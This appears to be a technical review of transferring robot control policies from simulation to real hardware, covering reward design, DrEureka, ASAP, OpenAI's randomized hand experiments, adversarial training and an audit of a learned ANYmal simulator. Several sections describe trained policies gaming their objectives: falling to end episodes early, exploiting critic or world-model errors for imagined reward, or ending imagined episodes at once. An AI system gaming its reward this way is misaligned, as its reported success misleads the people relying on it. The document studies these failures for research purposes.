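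Penalties also cause failures. If they are too high, the robot learns to stand still. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied most of them by a factor that starts at 0.3 and is raised to the power 0.997 after each round of training, which moves it towards 1. The factor is about 0.41 after 100 rounds and 0.94 after 1,000. They also limited the penalty for moving at the wrong speed. Without a limit, a robot early in training that is far from the commanded speed can lose less by falling over and ending the episode, which is a case of reward misspecification.

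### Rewards written by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write the reward for a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. An earlier system, Eureka, asks a language model for several reward formulas, trains a policy with each in simulation, and returns the results to the model to improve the best formula. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka's search therefore tends to select formulas without safety terms. DrEureka instructs GPT-4 to reward a steady body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay clear of their limits.

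The resulting reward formula multiplies its terms, so a robot moving at the right speed still gets little reward if it jerks or leans. The table shows how the policies performed on a real five-metre track with a target speed of 2 m/s.

| Reward | Randomization | Speed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | none | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| DrEureka | none | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
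| DrEureka | designed by people | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| DrEureka | chosen by GPT-4 within tested ranges, average | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| DrEureka | chosen by GPT-4 without tested ranges | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Designed by people | designed by people | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |

The top two rows both lack randomization, so the reward accounts for the difference between a robot that doesn't walk and one that walks at 1.21 m/s. Of all the walking experiments here, this one comes closest to showing a policy that benefits from what its simulator leaves out. However, GPT-4 wrote the two reward formulas separately, and they may differ in more than the safety terms. It is also unclear from the comparison whether the Eureka policy exploited false physics or just drove the simulated motors harder than the real ones could bear.

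The clearly dangerous behaviour came from policies trained with the safe reward but with randomization that GPT-4 chose without tested ranges. Of these 16 policies, 15 moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the protective cut-off for the motors. To get the tested ranges, Ma and colleagues changed one physical parameter at a time and noted where an already trained policy still succeeded. They used this intervention test to decide how much variation a policy can learn from.

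They also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator could only represent the ball as a rigid solid, while the real one was hollow and bouncy. This large mismatch did no visible harm. The robot, loosely strapped for safety, stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in a simulator full of random disturbances.

### Learning the correction from real motion

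*What Went Wrong?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that tries to find a simulator's errors automatically. It varies many simulator parameters, compares the simulated motion with recordings from the real robot, learns which parameters influence which part of the difference, and adjusts only those. This automates much of the parameter-by-parameter search that Muratore and colleagues had considered too slow for their balancing machines. In a puck-pushing task, the method raised the success rate on the real robot from 0% to 80% in one setting and from 20% to 75% in another. However, several combinations of parameters can produce the same motion, so a simulator that matches the recordings may still have the wrong friction.

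Adjusting parameters cannot supply an effect for which the simulator has no parameter. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, got round this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, by correcting its commands. They first trained policies in simulation to copy jumps, kicks and other movements from videos of people. The real robot then performed these movements while cameras and sensors recorded it. Replayed in the simulator, the same commands led to different motion. A second network, the *delta action model*, learned to adjust each command so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. In the corrected simulator the next state is

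s′ = f(s, a + Δ(s, a)),

where f is the original simulator, a the policy's command and Δ the adjustment. The researchers then trained the policy further in this simulator and ran it on the robot without Δ, since the real motors already behave as they do.

Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical example of simulator exploitation, in which a robot can jump in simulation because its simulated motors are too strong. A model that corrects the simulator would learn to weaken the commands to the legs. The simulated robot would then fail to jump, like the real one, and the policy could learn another approach. Their experiments measure how closely the robot follows the intended movement. The corrected simulator gave smaller errors than fitting parameters, randomizing, or predicting the difference in state as Golemo and colleagues had done, which is evidence of a mismatch and a successful repair.

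The correction acts through the joint commands, so it can probably imitate weak motors better than a slippery floor. It also learns only from movements the robot has already made, so further training could lead the policy to movements for which the correction is wrong. The method still uses penalties, including some for sliding feet and abrupt changes of command. Early in training, the penalties for bad landings led some policies to stay on the ground instead of jumping. Gao and colleagues therefore tolerated large deviations from the target movement at first and only small ones later.

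Other researchers continue to work on simulating the motors. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) refines the motor model to make four-legged robots run faster.

### Further training on the robot

A policy can also keep learning after it leaves the simulator. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 training runs on real hardware, using a robot arm that lifts a cube, a Go1 that follows joystick commands, and a small race car that has to park. It found that simply continuing the training can destroy what the policy learned in simulation.

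The problem starts with the *critic*, a second network that estimates the return that will follow an action. The policy learns by shifting towards actions that the critic rates highly. A critic trained in simulation is wrong about some actions on the real robot, and the policy shifts towards the ones it overrates. This leads the robot into unfamiliar situations, where the critic is even less reliable. In a simulated race car with slightly altered dynamics, As and colleagues saw the critic's overestimates spread as performance fell.

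In this case, the policy learns to exploit an error in the critic's estimate, and doing so lowers the real return. The simulator's physics caused the problem only by differing from the real physics, so this counts as a mismatch.

As and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how far a faulty critic can push one update of the policy off course:

β · C · qᴹ · e.

Here e is the critic's error, β is the size of the policy's learning step, and C measures how strongly the critic's error affects the policy. M is the number of critic updates per policy update, and q, which is below 1, is the share of the error left after each critic update. If every update removed a tenth of the error, 90% would remain after one and about 12% after twenty. The remedy is therefore to update the critic many times per policy update and keep the policy's steps small.

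They also mix the simulation data with the new data, so that the critic retains what it learned in simulation, and they carry over the internal state of the training algorithm. In their experiments, the full method improved the policies steadily, whereas common defaults, such as learning only from new data or updating the policy as often as the critic, could make training unstable. A person still had to reset the robot after every episode.

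## Robot arms and hands trained under randomized physics

Better motor models accounted for much of the walking robots' success. Pushing an object with an arm or turning one in a hand depends more on contact between surfaces, which is harder to measure than a motor. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI therefore relied heavily on domain randomization. Their experiments from 2017 to 2019 are still informative because they trained some policies without parts of the randomization and tested them on physical robots.

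### How random draws break a correlation

In the sliding-box example, suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 if the box stops within 1 cm of the mark. With friction fixed at 0.5, a push at 1 m/s always succeeds. If the simulator draws friction uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7 for each episode, that push succeeds only when friction is between about 0.455 and 0.554, which is a quarter of the draws, so its average return falls from 1 to 0.25. The best fixed speed, about 1.12 m/s, succeeds in only 31% of episodes. A policy that uses observations of the box to correct its position can succeed in nearly all of them, so training now favours it.

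Randomizing the delay works the same way. A policy that times its corrections for a delay of exactly 20 milliseconds then acts too early or too late in most simulators.

The designer has to decide which parameters to vary. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few that matter for the task, since some, like the mass of an idealized rolling ball, have no effect. They also suggest including a visible one, such as an object's size, to check that the program applies the values it samples.

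Most projects draw new values at the start of each episode and then hold them fixed, although Muratore and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for this. Changing the values at every step can make the physics unrealistic. For example, if the cubes in a stack change size while their positions stay the same, they either lose contact or overlap. *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) tested keeping one set of values per simulated copy for the whole of training, in a task where a robot arm tilted a maze to steer a marble to the centre. Policies adapted faster to the real maze when every copy drew new values for each episode, probably because a few fixed sets gave them fewer different simulators to learn from.

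The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. If a designer lets a mass vary from a quarter of its default to four times the default, a uniform draw falls below the default only 20% of the time. Drawing the logarithm of the mass uniformly makes lighter and heavier values equally likely.

### What a policy with memory can find out

A box at rest doesn't reveal how slippery the table is. If it lies 5.9 cm short of the mark, the next push needs a speed of 0.59 m/s at friction 0.3 but 0.84 m/s at friction 0.6. When starting positions vary, a policy that sees only the present position can't tell which speed is right. A policy that remembers its previous push can. If it released the box at 0.5 m/s and the box slid 4.2 cm, the friction coefficient is

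μ = v² / (2gd) = 0.25 / (2 × 9.81 × 0.042) ≈ 0.30.

A *recurrent* network can learn something equivalent to this calculation. It has an internal memory that it updates at each step with the new observation and, in some designs, the action it has just taken. The network isn't explicitly trained to estimate friction, but training strengthens any use of the memory that raises the return, and in randomized simulators, storing information about the current dynamics does so. That information is useful later only if the dynamics stay the same for long enough, which is one practical reason for holding values fixed within an episode.

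### Pushing a puck with a real arm, 2017

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a seven-jointed Fetch arm to push a puck to a random target on a table. The policy lost one point for every step the puck was too far from the target. On the real arm, a trial counted as a success if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target.

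The simulator varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the height of the table, and the puck's mass and friction. Friction ranged from 0.1 to 5, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times its default. The researchers did little calibration, and the same commands moved the real and simulated joints along clearly different paths.

They compared a recurrent policy with three that had no internal memory, one of which received its last eight states and actions as extra input. During training, the critic received the true parameter values, but the policy never did.

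| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | 91% | 25 of 28 |
| Last eight states and actions | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Current state only | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Current state only, trained without randomization | 51% | 0 of 10 |

Even these few trials show clearly that randomization helps. Recurrence plausibly helps too, but the difference between 25 of 28 and 14 of 20 could easily be luck.

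Peng and colleagues then retrained the recurrent policy several times, each time leaving out one kind of variation. Without sensor noise, it succeeded in 3 of 12 real trials. With a fixed interval between actions, it succeeded in 5 of 17, even though the randomization had lengthened the 40-millisecond interval by only 1 to 8 milliseconds on average. It succeeded in 13 of 27 trials with the puck's friction fixed, and in 14 of 22 with the masses of the arm fixed. Timing and noise therefore seem to have mattered more than the arm's mass.

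These tests show which kinds of variation the policy needed in training, but not whether the unrandomized policies had exploited a simulator error. Peng and colleagues also taped a packet of crisps under the real puck to change its contact with the surface, and the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Turning a cube in a robot hand, 2018

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints moved by tendons. The hand had to turn a block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one orientation, or reached 50 in a row.

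The simulator simplified the hand by applying torque directly to the joints instead of pulling on tendons, and by treating the soft fingertips as rigid. The researchers withheld the hand's touch and joint sensors from the policy because they couldn't model the sensors' errors. The policy received only the positions of the fingertips and the block, measured from outside the hand. Tan and colleagues had similarly found that the trotting Minitaur did better on the real floor with fewer sensor readings.

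The researchers grouped their randomizations into three kinds. *Physics* covered sizes, masses, friction, damping, motor strength and gravity. *Unmodelled effects* covered backlash, delays, imprecise motor commands, tracking markers that briefly vanish, and small random forces on the block. *Observation noise* covered errors in the measured positions. They trained one policy with all the randomizations and four with some left out. They gave each policy ten trials on the real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand changed during the tests.

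| Training simulator | Median goals in a row | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | 1–50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1–45 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 1–7 |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0–16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 0–6 |

Training needed both randomized physics and simulated unmodelled effects. Observation noise made little difference with the precise tracking system, but when cameras located the block instead, leaving the noise out reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Dropping the block is a capability failure, and the results don't show which friction value or delay the weaker policies had relied on, because the researchers left out whole groups of randomizations at once. Each row also describes only one trained policy.

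Even the best policy reached a median of only 13 goals on the real hand, compared with 50 in simulation. Randomization also slowed training. Learning the task in one fixed simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience, or an hour and a half of computing. Reaching the same level with all the randomizations took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours on more than 6,000 processor cores.

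Memory seemed to help a great deal. The recurrent policy reached a median of 13 goals, while two versions whose policies had no memory reached 3.5 and 3. However, the researchers tested the three at different times, and repairs often changed the hand in between. Better evidence comes from the simulator. Without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally well and fast, so memory helped only when the dynamics varied. After five seconds of handling a block, the recurrent network's memory was enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average 80% of the time.

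### Rubik's Cube and automatically widened ranges, 2019

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2018 policy's average fell from 18.8 goals to 4.0 after the researchers modified the hand. A new policy, trained with the old randomization ranges in an improved simulator, averaged 42.5 goals in simulation but 2.7 on the hand. In 2018 the researchers had alternated between adjusting the ranges and testing on the robot, so the ranges reflected information about that particular hand, although no policy trained on real data.

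Their replacement, *automatic domain randomization*, widens the ranges during training.

1. Every parameter starts with a range of zero width, at the value measured on the real robot.
2. The policy trains in simulators drawn from the current ranges.
3. Now and then the program sets one randomly chosen parameter to the edge of its range, draws the others as usual, and records how many goals the policy reaches.
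4. Once it has enough such records for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the edge outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the edge back.

The difficulty rises with the policy's skill. In simulation, policies trained this way improved much faster than policies trained on wide ranges from the start. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s².

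On the block task, a policy trained with the automatic ranges averaged 13.3 goals over ten real trials, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained for the same time with ranges chosen by hand. A policy trained for longer and on more computers averaged 32.0.

A conventional program computed the moves for solving the Rubik's Cube, and the hand had to perform them. The full test scramble consisted of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, more than almost any solution needs. Each policy attempted it ten times.

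| Ranges in training | How the policy knew the face angles | Mean successful moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by hand | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months, widest ranges | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
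| The same policy | cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Akkaya and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the width of the ranges, which they measure as the average logarithm of the width,

H = (1/d) · Σ log(highᵢ − lowᵢ),

for d parameters. But the policies with means of 17.8 and 26.8 had an H of 0.467 and 0.479, so the typical range was only about 1% wider for the better one. Longer training or chance probably explains most of that difference. The total training amounted to roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

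The clearest spurious correlation in the project was in the vision system, a separate network that learned to estimate the cube's position from labelled simulated images instead of from rewards. When trained without variation in lighting, colours and camera position, it misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4.0° in simulation and 128.8° on real images. Two random orientations differ by about 126.5° on average, so it was no better than guessing on real images. A network trained with the variation had a higher average error in simulation, 6.5°, but only 7.8° on real images. The first network had evidently relied on details of the rendering that real cameras don't reproduce.

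To study the policy's memory, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged 4 seconds. Erasing the memory partway through temporarily slowed the hand again. Randomizing the physics again also slowed it and made failures more likely, as one would expect if the policy was still acting on what it had inferred about the previous physics. The researchers counted flip times only from trials that reached 50 flips, so the later flips weren't faster just because trials with harder physics had ended early. In these tests the researchers changed the memory and physics directly, but nobody repeated them on the real hand.

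### Caution, hand-chosen ranges and missing effects

Randomization can make a policy too cautious. The wider the ranges of the physics parameters, the more likely a bold movement is to go wrong in some versions of the simulator, and a policy that can't distinguish these versions has to use movements that work tolerably in most of them. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) reports this on a real Sawyer arm trained to reach a point, push a block to a goal, and tilt a plate so that an object slid to a goal without falling off.

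They compared full randomization of 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, with a much simpler method called *random force injection*. This method keeps the simulator's parameters fixed but applies small random forces to the arm and the object at every step. The table shows how policies without memory performed on the real arm.

| Training simulator | Reaching, of 21 | Pushing, of 21 | Sliding, goal reached, of 7 | Sliding, object fell, of 7 |
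| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No randomization | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Full randomization | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

In the sliding task, the policy trained with full randomization kept the object from falling but never got it to the goal. The policy trained with random forces alone dropped the object four times and succeeded once.

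Random forces did at least as well as full randomization and took much less work to set up. Valassakis and colleagues spent several days setting the ranges for full randomization, but only a few hours setting the 7 to 13 ranges for random forces. In full randomization, the effect of each physical parameter depends on all the others, and some combinations made the simulator behave destructively. They deliberately limited the tuning for each task, so the comparison favours methods that need little of it. Full randomization might have performed better than random forces with months of tuning.

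The recurrent policies here did worse than the memoryless ones in most conditions and never did better on the real arm, though they tied at pushing with full randomization. Inferring the parameters was also difficult. The researchers suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds may have been too short for the policy to learn about its surroundings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues trained their successful recurrent policy on episodes of about four seconds. A lack of tuning is at least as likely an explanation.

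The 2018 hand also encountered effects that no simulator parameter represented. It sometimes got stuck when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that was missing from the simulator. It never managed more than a few rotations of a sphere, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that either the missing screw holes or the lack of variation in rolling behaviour caused this. Every simulator in the training set had the same omissions, so averaging across the simulators could not correct for them.

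### Training against an adversary

Random forces can stand in for some missing effects, but most random pushes are harmless. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second policy, the *adversary*, to choose the pushes that do the most damage. The two play a game in which one side's reward is the other side's loss. If R(μ, ν) is the return of the robot's policy μ against the adversary ν, training looks for

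max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν).

Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. If the policy relies on firm grip at one moment of the robot's stride, the adversary would learn to push the foot upward at that moment. In a simulation of a one-legged hopper, the adversary learned to counteract gravity and reduce friction when the foot was on the ground.

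Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and 50 with adversarial training on each of five simulated robots. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 7% higher than the best ordinary one on a running robot called HalfCheetah and 8% higher on a two-legged walker. The scores were nearly equal on the other three. Adversarial training helped more when the researchers changed the mass or friction after training. Ordinary policies lost much of their return, while adversarially trained ones generally kept more.

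All of these tests took place in simulation, so they show robustness to changes the researchers made, not to the errors of a real robot. The designer also has to choose where the adversary may push and how hard. If the adversary is too strong, the robot can't do the task and learns nothing useful. A push on the foot is a good substitute for a wrong friction value, but less obviously a good one for a delayed camera image.

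### Dexterous manipulation in 2026

Simulation is still the usual place for robots to learn skills that people find hard to demonstrate. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls reinforcement learning in simulation the workhorse for turning objects in the hand. Automatic domain randomization is also still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) used it to train a simulated hand for two billion frames to turn a cube, and tested a new way of exploring hand movements that draws on human postures.

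Touch, which OpenAI's researchers left out in 2018, has become more practical to simulate. The survey reports that a fast simulation of touch sensors, together with a calibration from motor current to torque, let a real hand hold a commanded grip force without training on real data. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) also describes force-sensitive grasping that transferred to a five-fingered hand without further training. Other projects add a little real-world data. In one, researchers trained a pen-spinning policy on simulated movements and refined it with fewer than 50 real ones, after which the hand could spin more than ten pen-like objects.

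Tests have also become more careful. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared randomization ranges chosen by hand, by an automatic procedure and by a language model, using the same simulator and computing budget. Researchers planned 50 real trials per task, repeated for three training runs, and two judges scored them without knowing which method they were watching. By comparison, the 2018 ablation had ten trials of one policy per condition.

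Success rates on real hands are still moderate when the task has several steps. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a hand had to grasp an object and then do a second task, using movements retrieved from successful simulated attempts. In 15 real trials per task, it completed both stages 10 times when the second task was pushing an object, 8 times when it was pressing a button, 6 times for twisting a knob, 6 times for pulling a drawer, and 4 times for picking up a second object. Most failures occurred during the second stage, and the grasps were generally stable.

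*DEXTERA* (2026) measured the effect of adding real data to simulated training data. Its policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but they faced the same gap between simulated and real hands. The researchers trained three kinds of policy on simulated data alone, then on an equal mixture of simulated and real data, and tested them on six combinations of task and robot.

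| Policy | Simulated data only | Simulated and real data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions | 35.0% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion policy, which refines random noise into actions | 15.8% | 55.8% |
| π0.5, a large policy that takes images and written instructions | 36.7% | 67.5% |

Adding real data raised the real success rate in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and raised the average success rate in simulation from 62.4% to 67.3%. Physics was probably not the main obstacle, since 343 of 390 physical replays of contact-rich movements succeeded. A replay repeats a movement that has already worked, whereas a policy has to choose its movements from camera images.

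## A four-legged robot trained inside a learned simulator

Nearly all the policies described so far trained in physics engines, which compute motion from equations, though a neural network sometimes replaced one part, such as the model of ANYmal's motors. A *learned simulator*, or world model, replaces the whole engine with a neural network that predicts how the robot will move. The designer doesn't have to write equations for friction or play in the gears, because the recordings used to train the network already contain their effects. However, the network's predictions are only reliable for motions similar to those in the recordings, and a policy keeps producing new motions as it trains.

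Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, built a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a version of the ANYmal robot.

### Running a network on its own predictions

The simulator describes the robot with 45 numbers: the body's speed, rotation and tilt, and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. The policy sends twelve target joint angles 50 times a second.

1. The program takes 32 consecutive states and commands from a recording, or 0.64 seconds of motion.
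2. The policy chooses a command based on the latest state.
3. The network predicts the next state, and the reward formula scores it.
4. The program adds the prediction to the history and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 100 imagined steps, or two seconds.
5. The PPO algorithm updates the policy using the rewards of 4,096 such imagined robots.

The network also predicts whether the robot's body hits the ground, which ends the imagined episode.

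After the first step, the network's input includes its own output, so errors feed back. Suppose each prediction adds an error e and multiplies the error already present by g. After h steps the total is

e · (1 + g + g² + … + g^(h−1)).

After 100 steps, this is about 312e if g is 1.02 but 43e if g is 0.98, even though the two networks are equally accurate one step ahead.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the network on eight steps of its own predictions at a time, so it would learn to recover from its own errors. The usual alternative, *teacher forcing*, gives the network the true recorded state before every prediction. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) compared the two methods on ten recorded episodes, holding each out of training once. After 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, the teacher-forced networks' error was 5.9 times that of the networks trained on their own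 predictions, and it was larger in all ten episodes. The teacher-forced networks were slightly more accurate one step ahead, so a test of only the next step would have favored the worse simulator.

### Policies that found the network's errors

Li and colleagues trained the network for 50 minutes on 6 million steps from a physics simulator. They then trained a walking policy inside the network in five minutes. On the real ANYmal D, this policy scored 0.90 for following speed commands, the same as a policy trained directly in the physics simulator on 250 million steps. They also ran a policy trained this way on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The network presumably inherited the physics simulator's errors and added its own, but together these did not visibly lower the score.

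Early in training, however, the predicted reward rose above the reward the policy would have earned in the physics simulator. Li and colleagues explain that the policy was exploiting small errors in the network's optimistic predictions. They kept collecting new data with the current policy and retraining the network on it, and the two rewards moved closer together.

This correction requires the robot to act on the bad predictions. The policy's overoptimistic behaviour caused an average of more than 20 failures during this stage. The researchers ran this stage in a physics simulator because that many collisions could have wrecked a real robot.

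### A penalty for disagreement

The follow-up, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, describes training from a fixed set of recordings, with no new data to correct the network. To discourage exploitation, the researchers gave the network five output branches, called heads, each of which predicts the next state. Where the recordings contain plenty of similar motion, the five predictions should agree. Elsewhere they are more likely to differ. The policy's reward becomes

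r − λ·u,

where r is the ordinary reward, u measures how much the five predictions differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a policy can choose between three behaviours. The numbers are invented.

| Behaviour | Imagined reward r | Disagreement u | Net reward, λ = 0.2 | Net reward, λ = 1 | Net reward, λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gait that works only in the network | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
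| Ordinary walking | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Standing still | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Training favours the false gait when λ is 0.2, walking when it is 1, and standing still when it is 2.

Li and colleagues saw this pattern on real robots. With λ at 0.2, policies earned high imagined rewards but walked unstably and collided often. With λ at 2, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1, they walked reliably. This is good evidence from hardware that policies exploited the simulator, because those that did best in imagination failed on the robot, and a stronger penalty for leaving well-recorded motion corrected the failure. It isn't clear from these results which prediction errors the failed policies had used.

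The recordings also mattered. The researchers trained policies on mixtures of simulated and real motion, each totaling a million steps, and scored them on the real ANYmal D.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained in a carefully tuned physics simulator scored 0.88. Adding some real data improved performance, but adding too much reduced it. Li and colleagues suggest that the real recordings lacked risky but informative motion, such as failures. They describe collecting only about 200,000 real steps, so the larger mixtures may have repeated some of them, which would have further reduced the variety.

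Singh found that disagreement in the released version of the network ranked predictions well by reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error at 100 steps. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. To cover 68% of them, as a well-calibrated estimate would, disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single λ in the disagreement penalty can correct the estimates at both horizons.

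The five heads also share 89% of the parameters behind each prediction. An error that all five make produces no disagreement and therefore no penalty.

### A recording without a fall

Li and colleagues had released their code, a trained network and one recording. Singh, an independent researcher, used these to audit the system without a graphics card, mostly on a 2017 laptop. Before training anything, Singh rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs and training updates matched those of the released code exactly.

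The recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated motion. The robot trots on flat ground, follows about twenty different speed commands, and never falls. The rebuilt simulators were trained on 7,991 steps of the recording, about 0.13% of the original 6 million.

To test policies outside the learned simulators, Singh built a model of ANYmal D in the physics engine MuJoCo and calibrated it on the same recording. This model replaced the original physics simulator, which needed a graphics card. None of the tests used a real robot. The substitute was at least good enough that the policy Li and colleagues had released fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

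Singh then trained new policies inside the learned simulators. The policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of physics episodes, while the policies trained in three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80. The policies from the rebuilt simulators had earned higher imagined returns, between 3.79 and 5.13, than the policy from the released simulator, which earned 2.07. These returns aren't strictly comparable because the rebuilt simulators had no disagreement penalty.

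Inside the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded training data as those of Li and colleagues' policy. For the policy trained in the released simulator, they were 1.9 times as far.

Singh describes this as exploitation of the simulator, which is consistent with the evidence. The policies found motions that the network rewarded but that led to falls under other physics. The spurious correlation was between these unfamiliar motions and staying upright, and it arose because the recording contained no example of such a motion ending in a fall.

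But the missing falls can't be the whole explanation, because the released simulator also predicted none of the eight falls of the policy trained inside it, and that policy still mostly walked. The recording was narrow in other ways too, as only 12.8% of the speed commands used in policy training were close to a recorded one.

Adding five heads and the disagreement penalty to a rebuilt simulator didn't help. One resulting policy stood still and another fell in every physics episode.

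Singh next generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, including random motion, and trained new simulators on them. In one of these simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so each extra step lowered the policy's total reward. The policy learned to end the imagined episode immediately, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Hwangbo and colleagues had limited a penalty in their reward to prevent similar behavior.

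This experiment is weak evidence of what a well-made simulator could do with that much data. Singh acknowledges scaling the 45 state numbers differently from the original and training on too little of the data, at most about a fifth of one pass through it.

### Better predictions, worse walking

To avoid these design mistakes, Singh changed the released simulator in small steps by *fine-tuning* it, or continuing to train its network, on new data from the MuJoCo model. Singh saved copies along the way and trained two or three policies in each of 18 copies.

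Each policy received a walking score in MuJoCo. At every step it earns

exp(−[(error in speed)² + (error in turning rate)²] / 0.25),

and zero after a fall. Singh introduced this score after an earlier measure had ranked two simulators third and fourth of nine although their policies never moved. Standing still scores 0.069, and Li and colleagues' own policy scores 0.942. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15 or broke down in training.

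| Size of each update | Fine-tuning updates | Copies that failed | Average walking score of each copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.61, 0.60, 0.40, 0.11 |
| Original | 20 | 4 of 4 | 0.15, 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 |
| Original | 80 | 4 of 4 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 |
| One tenth | 80 | 0 of 2 | 0.31, 0.30 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 of 2 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 of 2 | 0.10, 0.05 |

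The two policies trained in the released simulator scored 0.61 and 0.57. On held-out episodes of walking in MuJoCo, all 18 copies predicted the state one step and eight steps ahead more accurately than the released simulator did, but 13 of them failed. Only two copies were more accurate at 100 steps, the number of steps over which the policies trained.

If an engineer had chosen the three simulators with the lowest error one or eight steps ahead, all three would have failed.

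Singh searched for the point where policies stop walking, so the share of 13 in 18 can't be used to estimate how often fine-tuning does harm. All the copies also come from one network, and the policies were trained for only 500 updates, the most the laptop could handle. Even policies trained in the released simulator fell in about a third of episodes.

Singh's primary tests, chosen in advance, did not settle whether either of two checks ranks simulators better than short-range error does. One check measures how fast small errors grow, and the other measures whether predicted joint angles agree with predicted joint speeds. It also remained unclear whether error at 100 steps ranks the simulators by how well their policies walk, because the rank correlation was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

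Accuracy is still useful for rejecting bad simulators. When Singh added eight compressed copies of the released network, many of which predicted very badly, the correlation rose to 0.47, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.78.

### Where the optimizer goes

A test on recorded motion averages the prediction error over the states in the recording. A policy in training is affected by the errors in the states it visits, and those states change as it learns. Suppose simulator A has an average error of 0.10 on recorded motion and 0.50 elsewhere, while simulator B has errors of 0.08 and 2.00. B has the lower error on the test, but for a policy that spends half its time away from recorded motion, the average error is 0.30 in A and 1.04 in B.

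The optimizer makes this worse because it favours states where the network overestimates the reward. The same selection effect inflated the winner's score when an engineer compared two policies. Holding back part of the recording for testing doesn't help, because that part contains the same kind of walking.

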